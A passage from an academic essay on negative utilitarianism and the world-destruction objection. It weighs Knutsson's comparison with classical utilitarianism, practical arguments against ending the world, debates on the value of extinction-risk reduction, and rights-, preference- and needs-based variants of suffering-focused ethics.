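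Most people will reject the claim, because they think some of their experiences are good and not merely free of trouble. They can still accept much of Knutsson's comparison. Neither the replacement cases, which assume that happiness is real, nor his point about killing to prevent harm depends on the claim. He also says that a negative utilitarian need not agree with him about well-being. But without the claim, the comparison no longer answers the objection that the negative utilitarian's act wastes happiness. In the pinprick case, ten billion people lose 80 units of happiness each and nobody gets anything in return. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims lose just as much, but the world afterwards contains at least as much happiness as before. Someone who believes in happiness and considers only outcomes will find the negative utilitarian's act far worse.

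### What classical utilitarians can answer

J. J. C. Smart's answer in *Negative Utilitarianism* was that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer could be a classical world-exploder. Knutsson corrects him in a note: the classical criterion can make it right to kill everyone even if those now alive are happy on the whole and life is far better than Schopenhauer thought. One reason is that future welfare also counts, so the criterion would require killing a contented generation if its descendants' misery would outweigh all the happiness. Another is that a miserable minority can outweigh a happy majority. In a village where ninety people are at +10 and ten are at −100, the total is −100, although nine villagers in ten are glad to be alive. And an agent who can replace people with happier ones needn't be a pessimist at all. Smart was discussing an exploder, who replaces nobody, and he was nearly right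 about that case, but he should have said that a classical utilitarian would explode the world only if she expected total welfare from now on to be negative.

A better answer to the replacement cases is that classical utilitarians would rather add people than replace them. If the ruler could create the new people and also leave the old ones alive, there would be 180 units of happiness and 15 of suffering for each person now living, a net total of 165, compared with 90 from replacement. This would be the worst option for a negative utilitarian. For classical utilitarians, killing becomes right only when the present population takes up room or resources that would produce more well-being in others. The duty to replace people is therefore much rarer, but it remains, because Knutsson can specify that there isn't room for both populations, just as R. N. Smart specified that the weapon was painless.

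Some classical utilitarians would accept the killing. If only experiences matter, and it makes no difference whose they are, then replacing a happy person with a happier one is an improvement. Tännsjö has welcomed the prospect of happier beings succeeding us, although, as far as Knutsson knows, he has never endorsed killing anyone to bring it about. Accepting the killing is consistent, but it makes it harder to use R. N. Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism. Smart attributed the wickedness of destroying the world to the loss of enjoyment, but replacement produces more enjoyment than it ends, and most people still think it wrongs the victims. If that reaction does not count against classical utilitarianism, it is hard to see why a similar one should refute negative utilitarianism.

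Utilitarians can also say that a good person would develop a settled refusal to kill instead of calculating each time, as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended. Knutsson points out that the killing would still be right by the classical criterion whenever it had the best results. A negative utilitarian can also develop the same habits. Utilitarians can give practical reasons for thinking that killing everyone would never in fact be the best option, but Knutsson thinks these reasons help neither theory more than the other.

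The other response is to change the theory so that people are not replaceable. Peter Singer tried to do this over several editions of *Practical Ethics*, and Jeff McMahan (2025) reviews his attempts in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*. In the first edition, from 1979, Singer held that painlessly killing an animal that lacks self-awareness could be made up for by creating another with an equally good life. He treated persons differently because they want to go on living. He was then a preference utilitarian, so he counted the frustration of that desire against killing them. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected in a review that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too.

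Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it gains nothing. Having plenty of water is no reason to make ourselves thirsty. An unsatisfied desire counts as a negative, and satisfying it only cancels that negative, so new people's satisfied desires can't compensate for killing anyone. McMahan objects that nobody's life could then be worth living, as far as desires go, and that it would seem wrong to have children. To avoid this, Singer gave separate value to the happiness in new lives. But if that happiness can make up for all of a new person's frustrated desires, then enough of it, in enough new people, can also make up for killing someone who wants to live. If it can't, having children would again seem wrong.

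Singer treats desires as debts, and Knutsson makes a similar claim about experiences. On both views, nothing is ever better than neutral. Knutsson could accept the conclusion that McMahan considers absurd, but a classical utilitarian can't. Singer's view therefore doesn't help her much, because she would avoid replacement only by adopting something close to negative utilitarianism.

She could instead count only effects on those who exist already or will exist whatever she does. The happiness of replacements would then give her no reason to create them. But as Singer and McMahan both note, the misery of a child whose life was certain to be wretched would also give her no reason not to have it. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay comparing theories of population ethics, finds that few other theories avoid the problem. Those that count only present people, or only people who will exist in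 any case, reject replacement, as do some versions of a proposal by the economist Partha Dasgupta. Many others, including some designed to give special consideration to the people affected by a choice, endorse killing humans with excellent lives to make way for far better-off beings.

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) concedes that objections with a classical counterpart have "little force" when we compare the two theories, which is Knutsson's point. He therefore looks for an objection that classical utilitarianism does not face, and proposes a choice between two futures in which the same people live equally long lives. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If there are enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering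 than the torture, and a negative utilitarian must choose the second future.

Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that those who think no number of pinpricks can outweigh torture avoid this result. He also offers a counterpart for classical utilitarianism, which he considers worse than Gustafsson's case. In one future, everyone feels nothing good or bad for a century. In the other, one person is tortured for the whole century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny extra pleasure. For everyone else, the torture and the intense pleasure cancel out, so with enough people the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture, and a classical utilitarian must choose the second future. To show how reluctant people are to make such trades,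 Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people, about 45 per cent of whom would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of additional happy years.

A classical utilitarian can answer that people who refuse the trade are not imagining a pleasure as intense as the torture. Gustafsson makes a similar point about a milder version of the case, and Vinding thinks it begs the question. The exchange is inconclusive. Neither case involves anyone dying early, and Gustafsson's objection is about how to weigh happiness against suffering. If it succeeds, it gives a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism that does not depend on the world-exploder.

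### Critics who reject both theories

Knutsson's reply works against people who have to choose between the two theories, and against some others. He expects it to apply to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He thinks it may also apply to theories that aren't purely consequentialist. His example is a view that values well-being, beauty and courage. Such a view might require someone to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, if the killer could do it courageously.

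This reply doesn't work against McMahan, who rejects every form of utilitarianism. He believes that we have much stronger reason to protect existing people than to create new ones, but he doesn't think this is enough to rule out replacing people, because a large enough number of happy replacements could still outweigh one person's interest in living. For this and related reasons, he holds that there are constraints against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it, even when killing them would lead to a better outcome. He allows that extreme conditions might override these constraints in principle, but not that they ever do in practice. On this view, R. N. Smart's ruler and a ruler who replaces everyone commit the same wrong. McMahan can therefore reject classical utilitarianism for also approving of such killing, without thinking any better of negative utilitarianism.

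The reply also doesn't answer Arrhenius and Bykvist. They gave up the strong version of negative utilitarianism to look for a better one, not to adopt classical utilitarianism, so another objection to the classical theory doesn't make the strong version easier for them to accept.

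## The reply that destroying the world would not reduce suffering in practice

Pointing out that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection does not answer critics who reject both theories. To answer them, a defender of strong negative utilitarianism has to address the world-exploder directly. Many argue that no actual agent could kill everyone painlessly, as R. N. Smart's imagined weapon would, and be sure that no suffering would follow. A real attempt to end the world would probably cause more suffering than it prevented, and if so, the theory forbids it. This amounts to denying premise 2 for any realistic case.

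### Life could evolve again

John Watkins, whom the Center for Reducing Suffering lists among academics with negative utilitarian sympathies, gave one of the first replies of this kind in his 1963 symposium with Acton. He argued that if someone destroyed all life, it could evolve again and perhaps turn out worse. To end suffering permanently, the world-exploder would have to destroy the possibility of life, which is beyond human power.

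J. J. C. Smart answered him in 1989. Some experts think that the higher forms of life on Earth arose through a series of lucky accidents, so they would be unlikely to appear again. If those experts are wrong, the world-exploder should make sure that no life of any kind survives. Even if that proved impossible, the planet might be free of pain for hundreds of millions of years. Smart also pointed out that his brother had written about a world *exploder*, and he thought an explosion would leave no life on Earth. There may be suffering on planets of distant stars, but a negative utilitarian only has to minimise suffering as far as they can.

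Smart's argument was stronger than Watkins's. Negative utilitarianism compares the acts open to an agent, so a very long pause in suffering counts in favour of an act even if suffering eventually returns. Watkins needed to show that whatever evolved next would suffer more than we and our descendants would have. Knutsson thinks it is an open question whether a second civilisation on Earth would cause more suffering than ours if it spread through space. He adds that the planet might become uninhabitable before one could evolve.

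### Wild animals and the plan to abolish suffering

The ruler in R. N. Smart's example wipes out the human race, but Smart also calls the world-exploder "truly the saviour of mankind, and for that matter of the animals too". Killing all humans wouldn't save the animals. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) estimate that there are about ten thousand vertebrates and at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every human. Farms and cities have taken over much of wild animals' habitat, so human extinction would leave room for more of them, most of which would die young. It would also remove the only species that might one day help them. Magnus Vinding made this case in his 2015 book *Anti-Natalism and the Future of Suffering*, addressed to negative utilitarians tempted by extinction.

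Since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), Pearce has proposed using biotechnology to phase out suffering throughout the living world, first by changing the genes that make humans and other animals prone to it. He thinks genetic design could give every creature lifelong happiness. In his view, only humans or the superintelligent beings that may succeed us could carry this out, so a negative utilitarian who welcomes human extinction is naive.

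BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?* defends the plan with an analogy. The easiest way to abolish chronic pain would be to kill the people who have it, but nobody thinks this discredits the search for a cure. We take it for granted that doctors may not kill their patients or run unethical experiments on them. The analogy is a good defence of the project, which people of almost any moral outlook could support. It doesn't help strong negative utilitarianism, which has no rule against killing patients. A strong negative utilitarian can prefer the cure only if it leaves less suffering than the killing would. Pearce's programme would leave more suffering than Smart's weapon, because it would take generations and the weapon would end suffering today.

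The wild-animal reply also depends on what people would do. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, doubts that our descendants would help wild animals just because it had become easy. Environmentalists would resist, and even many vegans object to intervening in nature. People might also take wildlife to other planets, or simulate it on computers. If the chance that they do this on the scale of a million Earths is only 0.0001 per cent, as DiGiovanni supposes, the expected result is another Earth of suffering animals, which would cancel the benefit of relieving every wild animal here. Both his probability and Pearce's hope are guesses, but even mild pessimism about our descendants would turn the wild-animal reply into an argument for extinction.

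None of this applies to a weapon that kills animals as well as humans. A defender of negative utilitarianism then has to rely on Watkins's reply or on the difficulty of using the weapon successfully.

### Fear and failure

Pearce has also argued that nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life painlessly, and that even contemplating it would cause distress. Taken alone, this reply is weak. The distress would be small compared with the suffering of all future generations, a secret plan would frighten nobody, and R. N. Smart had already allowed that a somewhat painful end could be worth it under negative utilitarianism.

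Fear matters much more if the attempt fails, because the survivors have to live with what happened and with the thought that someone may try again. Failure is also the likely outcome. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that many possible causes of extinction are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and collapse societies than to kill everyone. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, Peter Wildeford comments that literal human extinction is very hard to bring about.

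A failed attempt could do harm for much longer than a few decades. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, written by anonymous supporters of the theory, warns that war or collapse might only delay humanity's expansion into space. The people who eventually expanded might have worse values than ours, since the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the widening of moral concern were perhaps not inevitable. They might also be more competitive and less careful with dangerous technology. The attempt could therefore greatly increase future suffering.

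### Cooperating with people of other values

Most people, including classical utilitarians, would regard destroying the world as about the worst thing anyone could do. Brian Tomasik sees this as a practical reason for negative utilitarians to have nothing to do with it. People with different aims usually get more of what they want by compromising than by fighting, and a small minority has the most to lose from a fight. If negative utilitarians became known for wanting to destroy the world, others would treat them as enemies and refuse to work with them, even on preventing suffering.

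The FAQ gives negative utilitarians a further reason to cooperate with others. For a negative utilitarian, the difference between no future and a decent one, in which people care to some extent about suffering, is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and a terrible one. Suppose an empty future contains no suffering, a decent one 40 units and a terrible one 1,000. Turning a terrible future into a decent one then prevents 960 units, and turning a decent future into an empty one prevents only 40 more. Nearly everybody wants to avoid the terrible future, so negative utilitarians can find plenty of allies in preventing it.

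This argument has a gap, because extinction would also prevent the terrible future. The figures support cooperation only if working with others is a more reliable way to avoid the worst outcomes than trying to end the world. That seems very likely for any real person or group, but it is a claim about what people can achieve, and the comparison between the three futures doesn't establish it.

Negative utilitarians can cooperate with others without coming to value human survival. The FAQ concludes that shelters that would let a few people survive a disaster and rebuild might be bad from a negative utilitarian point of view, since the rebuilt civilisation might be less humane. It still advises against hostile opposition. It says that negative utilitarians should explain their worry to the people who want shelters, and that perhaps both sides could agree to spend their effort on something else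 they both value. The FAQ calls this a moral trade.

A critic can object that these reasons for cooperating with others apply only while those others are alive. After a successful attempt, nobody would be left to retaliate or withhold cooperation, so an agent who was sure of success would lose nothing by making enemies of everyone.

### The argument from correlated decisions

Knutsson draws on ideas from Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) to describe an argument that would apply even to such an agent.

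1. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, so it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do and face similar choices.
2. When I make a choice, I learn something about how such agents choose, just as I would learn something about a twin's likely answer by noticing my own.
3. If I override everyone else's values by killing them, I should therefore think it somewhat more likely that agents elsewhere override values too, including mine.
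4. A small change in that likelihood, across enough agents with enough at stake, can outweigh everything I would achieve here.

Suppose that destroying this world would prevent 100 units of suffering. A million similar agents elsewhere can each either pursue their own aims in a way that causes one unit of suffering or hold back out of respect for others. If my decision to kill makes me think each of them is 0.1 percentage points less likely to hold back, I should expect 1,000 more units of suffering elsewhere, ten times the amount I prevent here.

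The argument requires a non-causal decision theory, on which an agent may consider what a choice is evidence of as well as what it causes. Causal decision theorists reject this. They think that because my choice has no effect on agents in distant galaxies, I should ignore any evidence it gives about them. The argument also depends on which agents resemble me. If they are mostly negative utilitarians with weapons of their own, then my using mine is evidence that they will use theirs, which a negative utilitarian should welcome. The argument reaches its intended conclusion only if my choice is evidence about agents whose values differ from mine. It is hard to say how strong that evidence could be, and the result depends heavily on its strength. Knutsson thinks the argument defends classical utilitarianism just as well as negative utilitarianism.

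### An illustrative calculation

Suppose future suffering will be 100 if nobody tries to end the world, 0 if an attempt succeeds completely and 150 if it fails. If an attempt has probability p of succeeding, the expected suffering is 150 × (1 − p). This is below 100 only if p is greater than one third, so an agent who thinks success is less likely than that would expect an attempt to increase suffering.

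However, the attempt must be compared with patient cooperation as well as with doing nothing. Suppose cooperation would cut future suffering to 40. The expected suffering from an attempt, 150 × (1 − p), is below 40 only if p is above about 73 per cent. The required probabilities are higher still if success is incomplete because life evolves again or animals survive.

| Suffering left after a success | Chance of success needed to beat doing nothing (100) | Chance of success needed to beat cooperation (40) |
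|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 73% |
| 30 | 42% | 92% |
| 60 | 56% | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even an attempt that was certain to succeed would leave more suffering than cooperation. The attempt also needs a higher chance of success if failure would cause more suffering. If failure led to 400 units of suffering and success to none, the attempt would need a 75 per cent chance of success to beat doing nothing and a 90 per cent chance to beat cooperation.

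These numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour the critic. Someone who expects 140 units of suffering if nobody acts, and who has no faith in cooperation, would need less than a 7 per cent chance of success. The practical replies are therefore only as strong as the estimates behind them. A despairing person will tend to make estimates that weaken these replies, by thinking that the future is hopeless and that other people are useless as allies.

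### Good dispositions and rules

That is a reason not to let anyone make such a decision by calculating, and so a reason for the settled refusal to kill that Hare recommended. This approach is known as indirect utilitarianism. People who calculate case by case make mistakes, deceive themselves and frighten others, so firm rules and a good character should lead to better results.

The FAQ gives two reasons for such a rule. The first is that extinction is irreversible, while we still know little about pleasure and suffering, and learning more may change what we care about. The second is the "unilateralist's curse". When several people could each take a drastic step alone, the person most inclined to take it determines whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its benefits. If ten people could act, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that they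 should, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 40 per cent. A shared rule against acting alone prevents one person's misjudgement from deciding the outcome for everyone.

The FAQ also appeals to doubt about one's own values. For people who value happiness in itself, losing a flourishing future in space would be an unprecedented catastrophe, so even a small chance that they are right should count. DiGiovanni disputes this kind of reasoning because the stakes grow with the size of the future for someone who adds up suffering, just as they do for someone who adds up happiness. Doubt about values is therefore a weaker reason to preserve the future than the FAQ suggests, though it still counts against taking an irreversible step.

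Knutsson objects that, on this approach, the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, an objection that applies to both theories. He also argues that the best dispositions vary from person to person, so if killing everyone could ever be right, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president, a dictator or the head of a company, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances. He adds that if indirect utilitarians let people calculate sometimes, a decision with such enormous stakes seems an obvious time to do so.

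These additions are less convincing than the original objection. Powerful people's mistakes would do the most damage, so they may need the firmest rule. High stakes make it more important to get the answer right, but no easier. Knutsson himself mentions, on the other side, that people pick up subtle signs of one another's dispositions, and that anyone open to killing everybody might seem too unsettling to accomplish much. Still, the original objection is enough for his purpose. A negative utilitarian who follows a good rule against killing everyone can still believe that, on some occasion, the rule kept them from doing what was right.

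### Whether preventing extinction reduces suffering

A person who would never cause human extinction can still wonder whether to help prevent it. Supporters of suffering-focused ethics disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about what would happen in space. If our descendants settled other planets, there could be astronomically many sentient beings, and some of them would suffer. For someone who gives happiness no weight, this looks like a reason to hope they never do.

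Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is worthwhile on most consequentialist views. One of their arguments is that if humans die out, another species that evolves on Earth, or beings from elsewhere, might settle space instead. Their values would probably be further from ours than our descendants' would be, so a pessimist about human expansion should be even more pessimistic about theirs. DiGiovanni replies that human survival would then mean less suffering only if x is greater than 1/p, where p is the probability that others settle space if humans die out and x is how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. If p is one in four, the others would have to be more than four times as bad. They would also start millions or billions of years later and reach less of the universe, so they would have to be worse still. He thinks nobody knows enough about other civilisations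 to say that the condition holds.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. They put the chance of this at 20 per cent and assume that, if so, a quarter of altruistic effort would go into relieving it. They assume that future agents will devote forty times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the opposite, such as cruelty. About 5 per cent of these combined resources would then go towards reducing suffering and 2.5 per cent towards creating it. On these figures, humanity's survival prevents twice as much suffering as it causes.

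DiGiovanni accepts everything here except the ratio of forty to one. He thinks ten to one is the highest we could justify, partly because agents who think they are helping may increase suffering by spreading life. The same calculation then gives 4.5 per cent for reducing suffering and 10 per cent for creating it, which reverses the conclusion. The two figures would be equal at a ratio of twenty-one to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their own inputs "wild guesses", and we could not learn from any evidence whether the true ratio, billions of years from now, will be above or below twenty-one to one.

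They place less weight on a third argument, that we should keep humanity going so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Descendants wise enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway. In the worst futures, the agents in charge are indifferent or malicious and wouldn't hold back. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of deciding later adds only 0.07.

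Their most practical argument is that work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace and international coordination, which most people concerned about suffering want too. They roughly estimate that preventing lesser catastrophes adds about half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that coordination is valuable, but argues that anyone who mainly wants more of it should promote it directly.

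Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that for the most sceptical suffering-focused view, targeted work against extinction is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral". They make an exception for extinction caused by AI, since the AI might settle space. The supporters of suffering-focused views whom they quote disagree with one another. Pearce thinks it is far from obvious whether the work is worthwhile, and stresses what our successors might do for the rest of the universe. Gloor finds most of it unpromising from a suffering-focused point of view and thinks some of it may do harm. Tomasik, who was once more hopeful, no longer supports efforts against extinction risks other than AI, and recommends projects that reduce suffering more clearly.

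More recent writers haven't settled the matter. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance, and that a strong form of this ignorance makes work against existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks how far, if at all, human survival is morally desirable. He notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds if we came to see them mainly as tools. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a direct response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, raises further uncertainties about their thesis. These doubts are relevant to people who value happiness as well as to negative utilitarians.

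These doubts concern how much effort to put into preventing extinction, and they don't support causing it. DiGiovanni, the sharpest critic here, says there are strong arguments against trying to raise the risk of extinction, because doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, violate the values of nearly everyone else and make lesser catastrophes more likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering also cautions against concluding prematurely that human extinction would be desirable, because we know little about life elsewhere or what our descendants would do.

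### The stipulated case

Negative utilitarians therefore have good practical reasons not to try to destroy the world, and to oppose anyone who does. But R. N. Smart could have accepted all of these reasons. His ruler has a weapon that works instantly and painlessly, so the attempt does not fail and nobody has time to be afraid. We can also suppose that the weapon kills all animals, that life never returns, and that the universe is otherwise empty, so there are no aliens to settle it and no distant agents whose decisions might resemble the ruler's. If the ruler knows all this, and no gentler method would leave less suffering, negative utilitarianism requires the ruler to use the weapon.

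The FAQ concedes something close to this when it allows that, even on the preference-based version, extinction would be best in theory if enough frustration lay ahead. It adds that every view on which something is bad will favour extinction in some imaginable circumstances, since we can always imagine a future with enough of the bad thing in it. That is true, but the views differ in how much is enough. A classical utilitarian prefers an empty world only if the future would contain more misery than happiness, while for a strong negative utilitarian a single toothache is enough to make the empty world better.

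Even if we judged the theory only by its advice about the real world, the practical replies would give a strange explanation of why the killing is wrong. In the example with a one-in-three threshold, a negative utilitarian who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent must leave everyone alive, but one who puts it at 40 per cent must make the attempt. Most people think the victims' lives matter regardless of the killer's chance of success.

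## Suffering-focused views that forbid the killing

Someone who gives priority to suffering can agree that the killing is wrong, but only by changing the theory. If the only test of an act is how much suffering it leaves, a painless and certain end to the world passes. Several philosophers have therefore added to the test or changed what it measures, so that R. N. Smart's ruler does wrong even if everything goes to plan.

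### A right not to be killed

The simplest addition is a theory of rights. In 1996 the philosopher Clark Wolf defended the principle that decisions about population should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. He saw that someone might propose to do this by secretly and painlessly killing the miserable and needy. He answered that people would find out and live in fear, and that policy makers, in general, have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. On this view the ruler isn't entitled to use his weapon, even though it may well leave less suffering than any alternative.

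Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, explains how a duty to reduce suffering can coexist with other principles. He states negative utilitarianism as the claim that acts are "presumptively obligatory" to the extent that they mitigate ill-being, which means the obligation holds unless something defeats it. For a pure consequentialist, only other consequences could defeat it. A pluralist also recognises honesty, loyalty and rights, and may let some of these override consequences in at least some circumstances. If we add a right to life, the rule is roughly to choose, from the acts that violate nobody's rights, the one that leaves the least suffering.

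Wolf finds the negative duty attractive because of a choice between two policies for a world of six billion destitute people. One policy would give all of them good lives. The other would leave them as they are and add a vast number of blissfully happy people. Wolf thinks choosing the second would be a mistake, because other people's bliss does nothing for those in misery. But he admits that the duty to mitigate misery, taken alone, also seems to recommend painless extinction. He quotes the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that Martians may be negative utilitarians, in which case we should hope they don't find us.

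Most people believe in the right independently of the world destruction argument, and it also explains why the surgeon may not kill one patient for his organs. Wolf thinks the burden of proof falls on pure consequentialists, who would have to show why he shouldn't accept an obligation not to murder people even when murder would have results at least as good. He thinks nobody has ever done so. This is a fair answer to a critic who suspects that the right is there only to block the argument's conclusion, though it doesn't explain where the right comes from.

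The right has to limit what the ruler may do, not just make murder one more thing to minimise. Suppose ten billion people are alive and half a million are murdered every year. Killing everyone now would be ten billion murders, but after 20,000 years the ordinary murders would exceed that number. If humanity would otherwise last longer than that, a ruler trying to minimise murders would have to kill everyone now.

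Wolf's "in general" also leaves room for exceptions, and it is hard to do without them. Arrhenius and Bykvist point out that an absolute ban on torture would forbid torturing a couple of Nazis even if nothing else could have prevented the Holocaust. If the ban allows exceptions in such cases, somebody has to decide how much suffering justifies one. Arrhenius and Bykvist see no reason why this should be easier for a believer in constraints than for a consequentialist.

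This matters because the future may be very long. Suppose killing is permissible when it saves more than a hundred people from torture for each person killed. A ruler could then kill ten billion people if the future would otherwise contain more than a trillion tortured lives. That verdict is much less absurd than the one Smart drew from a few toothaches, and many people who aren't negative utilitarians would hesitate over it. But the exception has to cover only severe suffering. If enough toothaches can be as bad as a trillion tortures, a long enough future of toothaches would also permit the killing.

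A right not to be killed doesn't cover cases in which nobody kills. Suppose an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity instantly and painlessly, and the ruler could deflect it by pressing a button. Letting it hit would leave less suffering and violate nobody's right not to be killed, so the combined rule would require him to let it hit. Wolf could add a right to be rescued. Each such addition makes the view more believable, but fewer choices then depend on the duty to minimise suffering. The resulting view is a pluralist ethics that includes a negative utilitarian duty, and is no longer strictly a version of negative utilitarianism.

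### The wish to go on living

Other defenders keep a single principle but change what is to be minimized. Erich Kadlec complained in 2008 that Smart had ignored the well-known fact that nearly everybody likes living and would regard being killed as the greatest evil anyone could do to them. This reply fails if suffering means felt misery, because someone who dies instantly never feels that evil, so it works only if things can be bad for people without their noticing.

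Chao (2012), in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, argues that a person's preferences can be frustrated without their knowing it. If a friend spreads vicious rumours about you all your life, your preferences for a good reputation and a trustworthy friend are frustrated, even if you never find out and nobody treats you any differently. Chao uses the same reasoning to explain why it is wrong to painlessly kill a hermit whom nobody will miss, and he extends it to the destruction of the world. He concludes that the usual objection to negative utilitarianism "no longer holds any weight" against a version based on preferences. But he also says that the harm of destroying the world has to be weighed against the harm of letting it continue, so whether the killing is wrong depends on which is greater.

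The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* defends a related version, which counts what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. On this version, extinction is a great evil that only preventing a greater one could justify. The FAQ also accepts that, on the experience-based version, a painless end to the universe would in theory be good.

Arrhenius and Bykvist doubt that the dead can have frustrated preferences. In reply, the FAQ proposes counting all unsatisfied preferences in the history of the universe, including those of the dead. Alternatively, we could think in terms of life goals. The earlier someone who wants to live dies, the further they fall short of their goal. Both replies make sense of the ordinary belief that death can be a misfortune for the person who dies.

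They do have odd consequences. The FAQ considers an ancient people whose inscriptions ask that their remains be sent to the moon. These people would probably not have kept that wish if they had been better informed, but if they would have, the version that counts past preferences would make it important to send the remains there. The FAQ accepts this and adds that other forms of preference utilitarianism may have the same problem.

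Arrhenius and Bykvist also object that humanity's survival would frustrate more preferences than the killing, since future people will have countless unfulfilled wishes. The FAQ concedes that this could make extinction best in theory, but replies that extinction would be worse if the people alive now outnumbered all who would come later, or if life improved until hardly anyone had unmet wishes. That is true, but the ruler would still have to find out whether either condition held before he knew whether to spare anyone.

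Chao could give a stronger answer, because he minimises the average frustration per person, not the total. He adopted the average to deal with puzzles about population size, but it also matters for world destruction. Suppose that killing the ten billion people now alive would cause each of them 50 units of frustration. If the ruler spares them, they and the 90 billion people born later will each have 20 units over a normal life. In a variant based on Arrhenius and Bykvist's case of very long, satisfying lives, nobody else is born, and small disappointments add up to 60 units for each person spared.

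| Case | Total if killed | Total if spared | Average if killed | Average if spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lives, then 90 billion more people | 500 billion | 2,000 billion | 50 | 20 |
| Very long lives, nobody born later | 500 billion | 600 billion | 50 | 60 |

In the first case, the total version favours killing everyone, while the average version favours sparing them. Averaging therefore answers the objection when it concerns only the number of future people. When people would live very long lives, both versions still favour killing them.

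A defender could say that someone with a thousand good years ahead has more to lose, so killing them causes much more than 50 units of frustration. Suppose that losing a year of life frustrates a person by g units, and living through it frustrates them by f. The ruler should then spare everyone for whom g is greater than f, however long they will live. This protects people with satisfying lives, but only because g makes each good year a reason to spare them, as happiness does in classical utilitarianism. The view is then close to classical utilitarianism about people who already exist, and stays negative only about creating new ones. Some defenders would welcome this, since the FAQ presents the aim of making people happy, rather than making happy people, as a main attraction of such views.

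The FAQ objects to average utilitarianism because, in a world where the average life is miserable, adding slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement. Minimising average frustration has the same problem. Minimising total frustration has the opposite problem, since it makes creating someone with 99 per cent of their preferences satisfied worse than creating nobody. The FAQ admits that this is plausibly quite counterintuitive. All these versions also protect beings only as far as they want to live. A newborn baby may have no such wish, and a contented person who didn't care about tomorrow would have little protection.

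No version of this kind can rule out the killing completely. Giving the wish to live priority over every other preference would not help, at least if we compare the total number of frustrated wishes. Everyone born later will die too, and many of them will want to live, so by ending humanity now the ruler could prevent more frustrated wishes to live than he causes.

### Häyry's theory of needs

The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry gives up minimising when people's interests conflict. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) proposes a negative utilitarianism with two fundamental needs: not to suffer, and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed" by others who prevent one from living by one's own will or reason. He holds that frustrating the second need is as bad as frustrating the first, even if it causes no pain. He gives no weight to happiness or to acquired wants, such as the desire for a new smartphone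 every other year.

Häyry determines whether a situation gives anyone a duty by asking five questions about it and the person, group or species it affects.

1. Does the situation frustrate one of their fundamental needs? If not, it creates no duty.
2. In what way do they govern themselves? A person may do so by reasoning, a group through a shared will and an animal by instinct.
3. Do they accept the situation? If they do, nobody has a duty to change it. Where there is no evidence, we should assume that they don't.
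4. Can they change it themselves? If so, it would be prudent to, but no moral duty arises beyond leaving them free to do it. If not, others have a prima facie duty to help, meaning one that further considerations can override.
5. Would helping frustrate the fundamental needs of anyone else? If not, the duty stands. If it would, Häyry defers the case.

Deferring a case means handing it to a separate inquiry, which should take account of every reasonable moval view. Häyry doubts that we can measure and compare even suffering alone, and thinks that measuring and comparing suffering and autonomy together is plainly unworkable. His example is the stockbrokers who killed themselves after the Wall Street Crash of 1929 and left their families destitute. They had a claim to decide about their own lives, but this claim conflicted with their families' needs, so he would not let their autonomy settle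 the matter.

Häyry applies the procedure to a "Big Red Button" that would make humankind vanish instantly. Continued existence frustrates people's needs, but humankind can collectively accept this. If it does, the analysis stops at the third question, and nobody has a duty to press the button. People who disagree may end their own lives but not other people's. If everyone agreed to die out, the analysis would stop at the fourth question, and dying out would be rational but still not the duty that Smart derived from negative utilitarianism.

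However, pressing the button isn't wrong merely because nobody has a duty to press it. To show that it is wrong, Häyry relies on a prima facie right to live, which he bases on autonomy. We can test this right by treating the killing as the situation in question. The victims don't accept it and can't prevent it, so others, including the ruler, have a duty to keep them alive. But if they live, they will have children, whose needs will also go unmet. Häyry counts the frustration of possible children when he argues against having them, so he would have to count it here too. Under the fifth question, the case then needs further inquiry. That inquiry would no doubt give us grounds to condemn the ruler, but some of them would come from outside the theory.

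The step about acceptance is also doubtful, because nobody has asked humankind whether it accepts its suffering. Some people in agony don't accept theirs, and future people are unable to. Surprisingly, a theory so concerned with individual autonomy lets a species accept suffering on its members' behalf.

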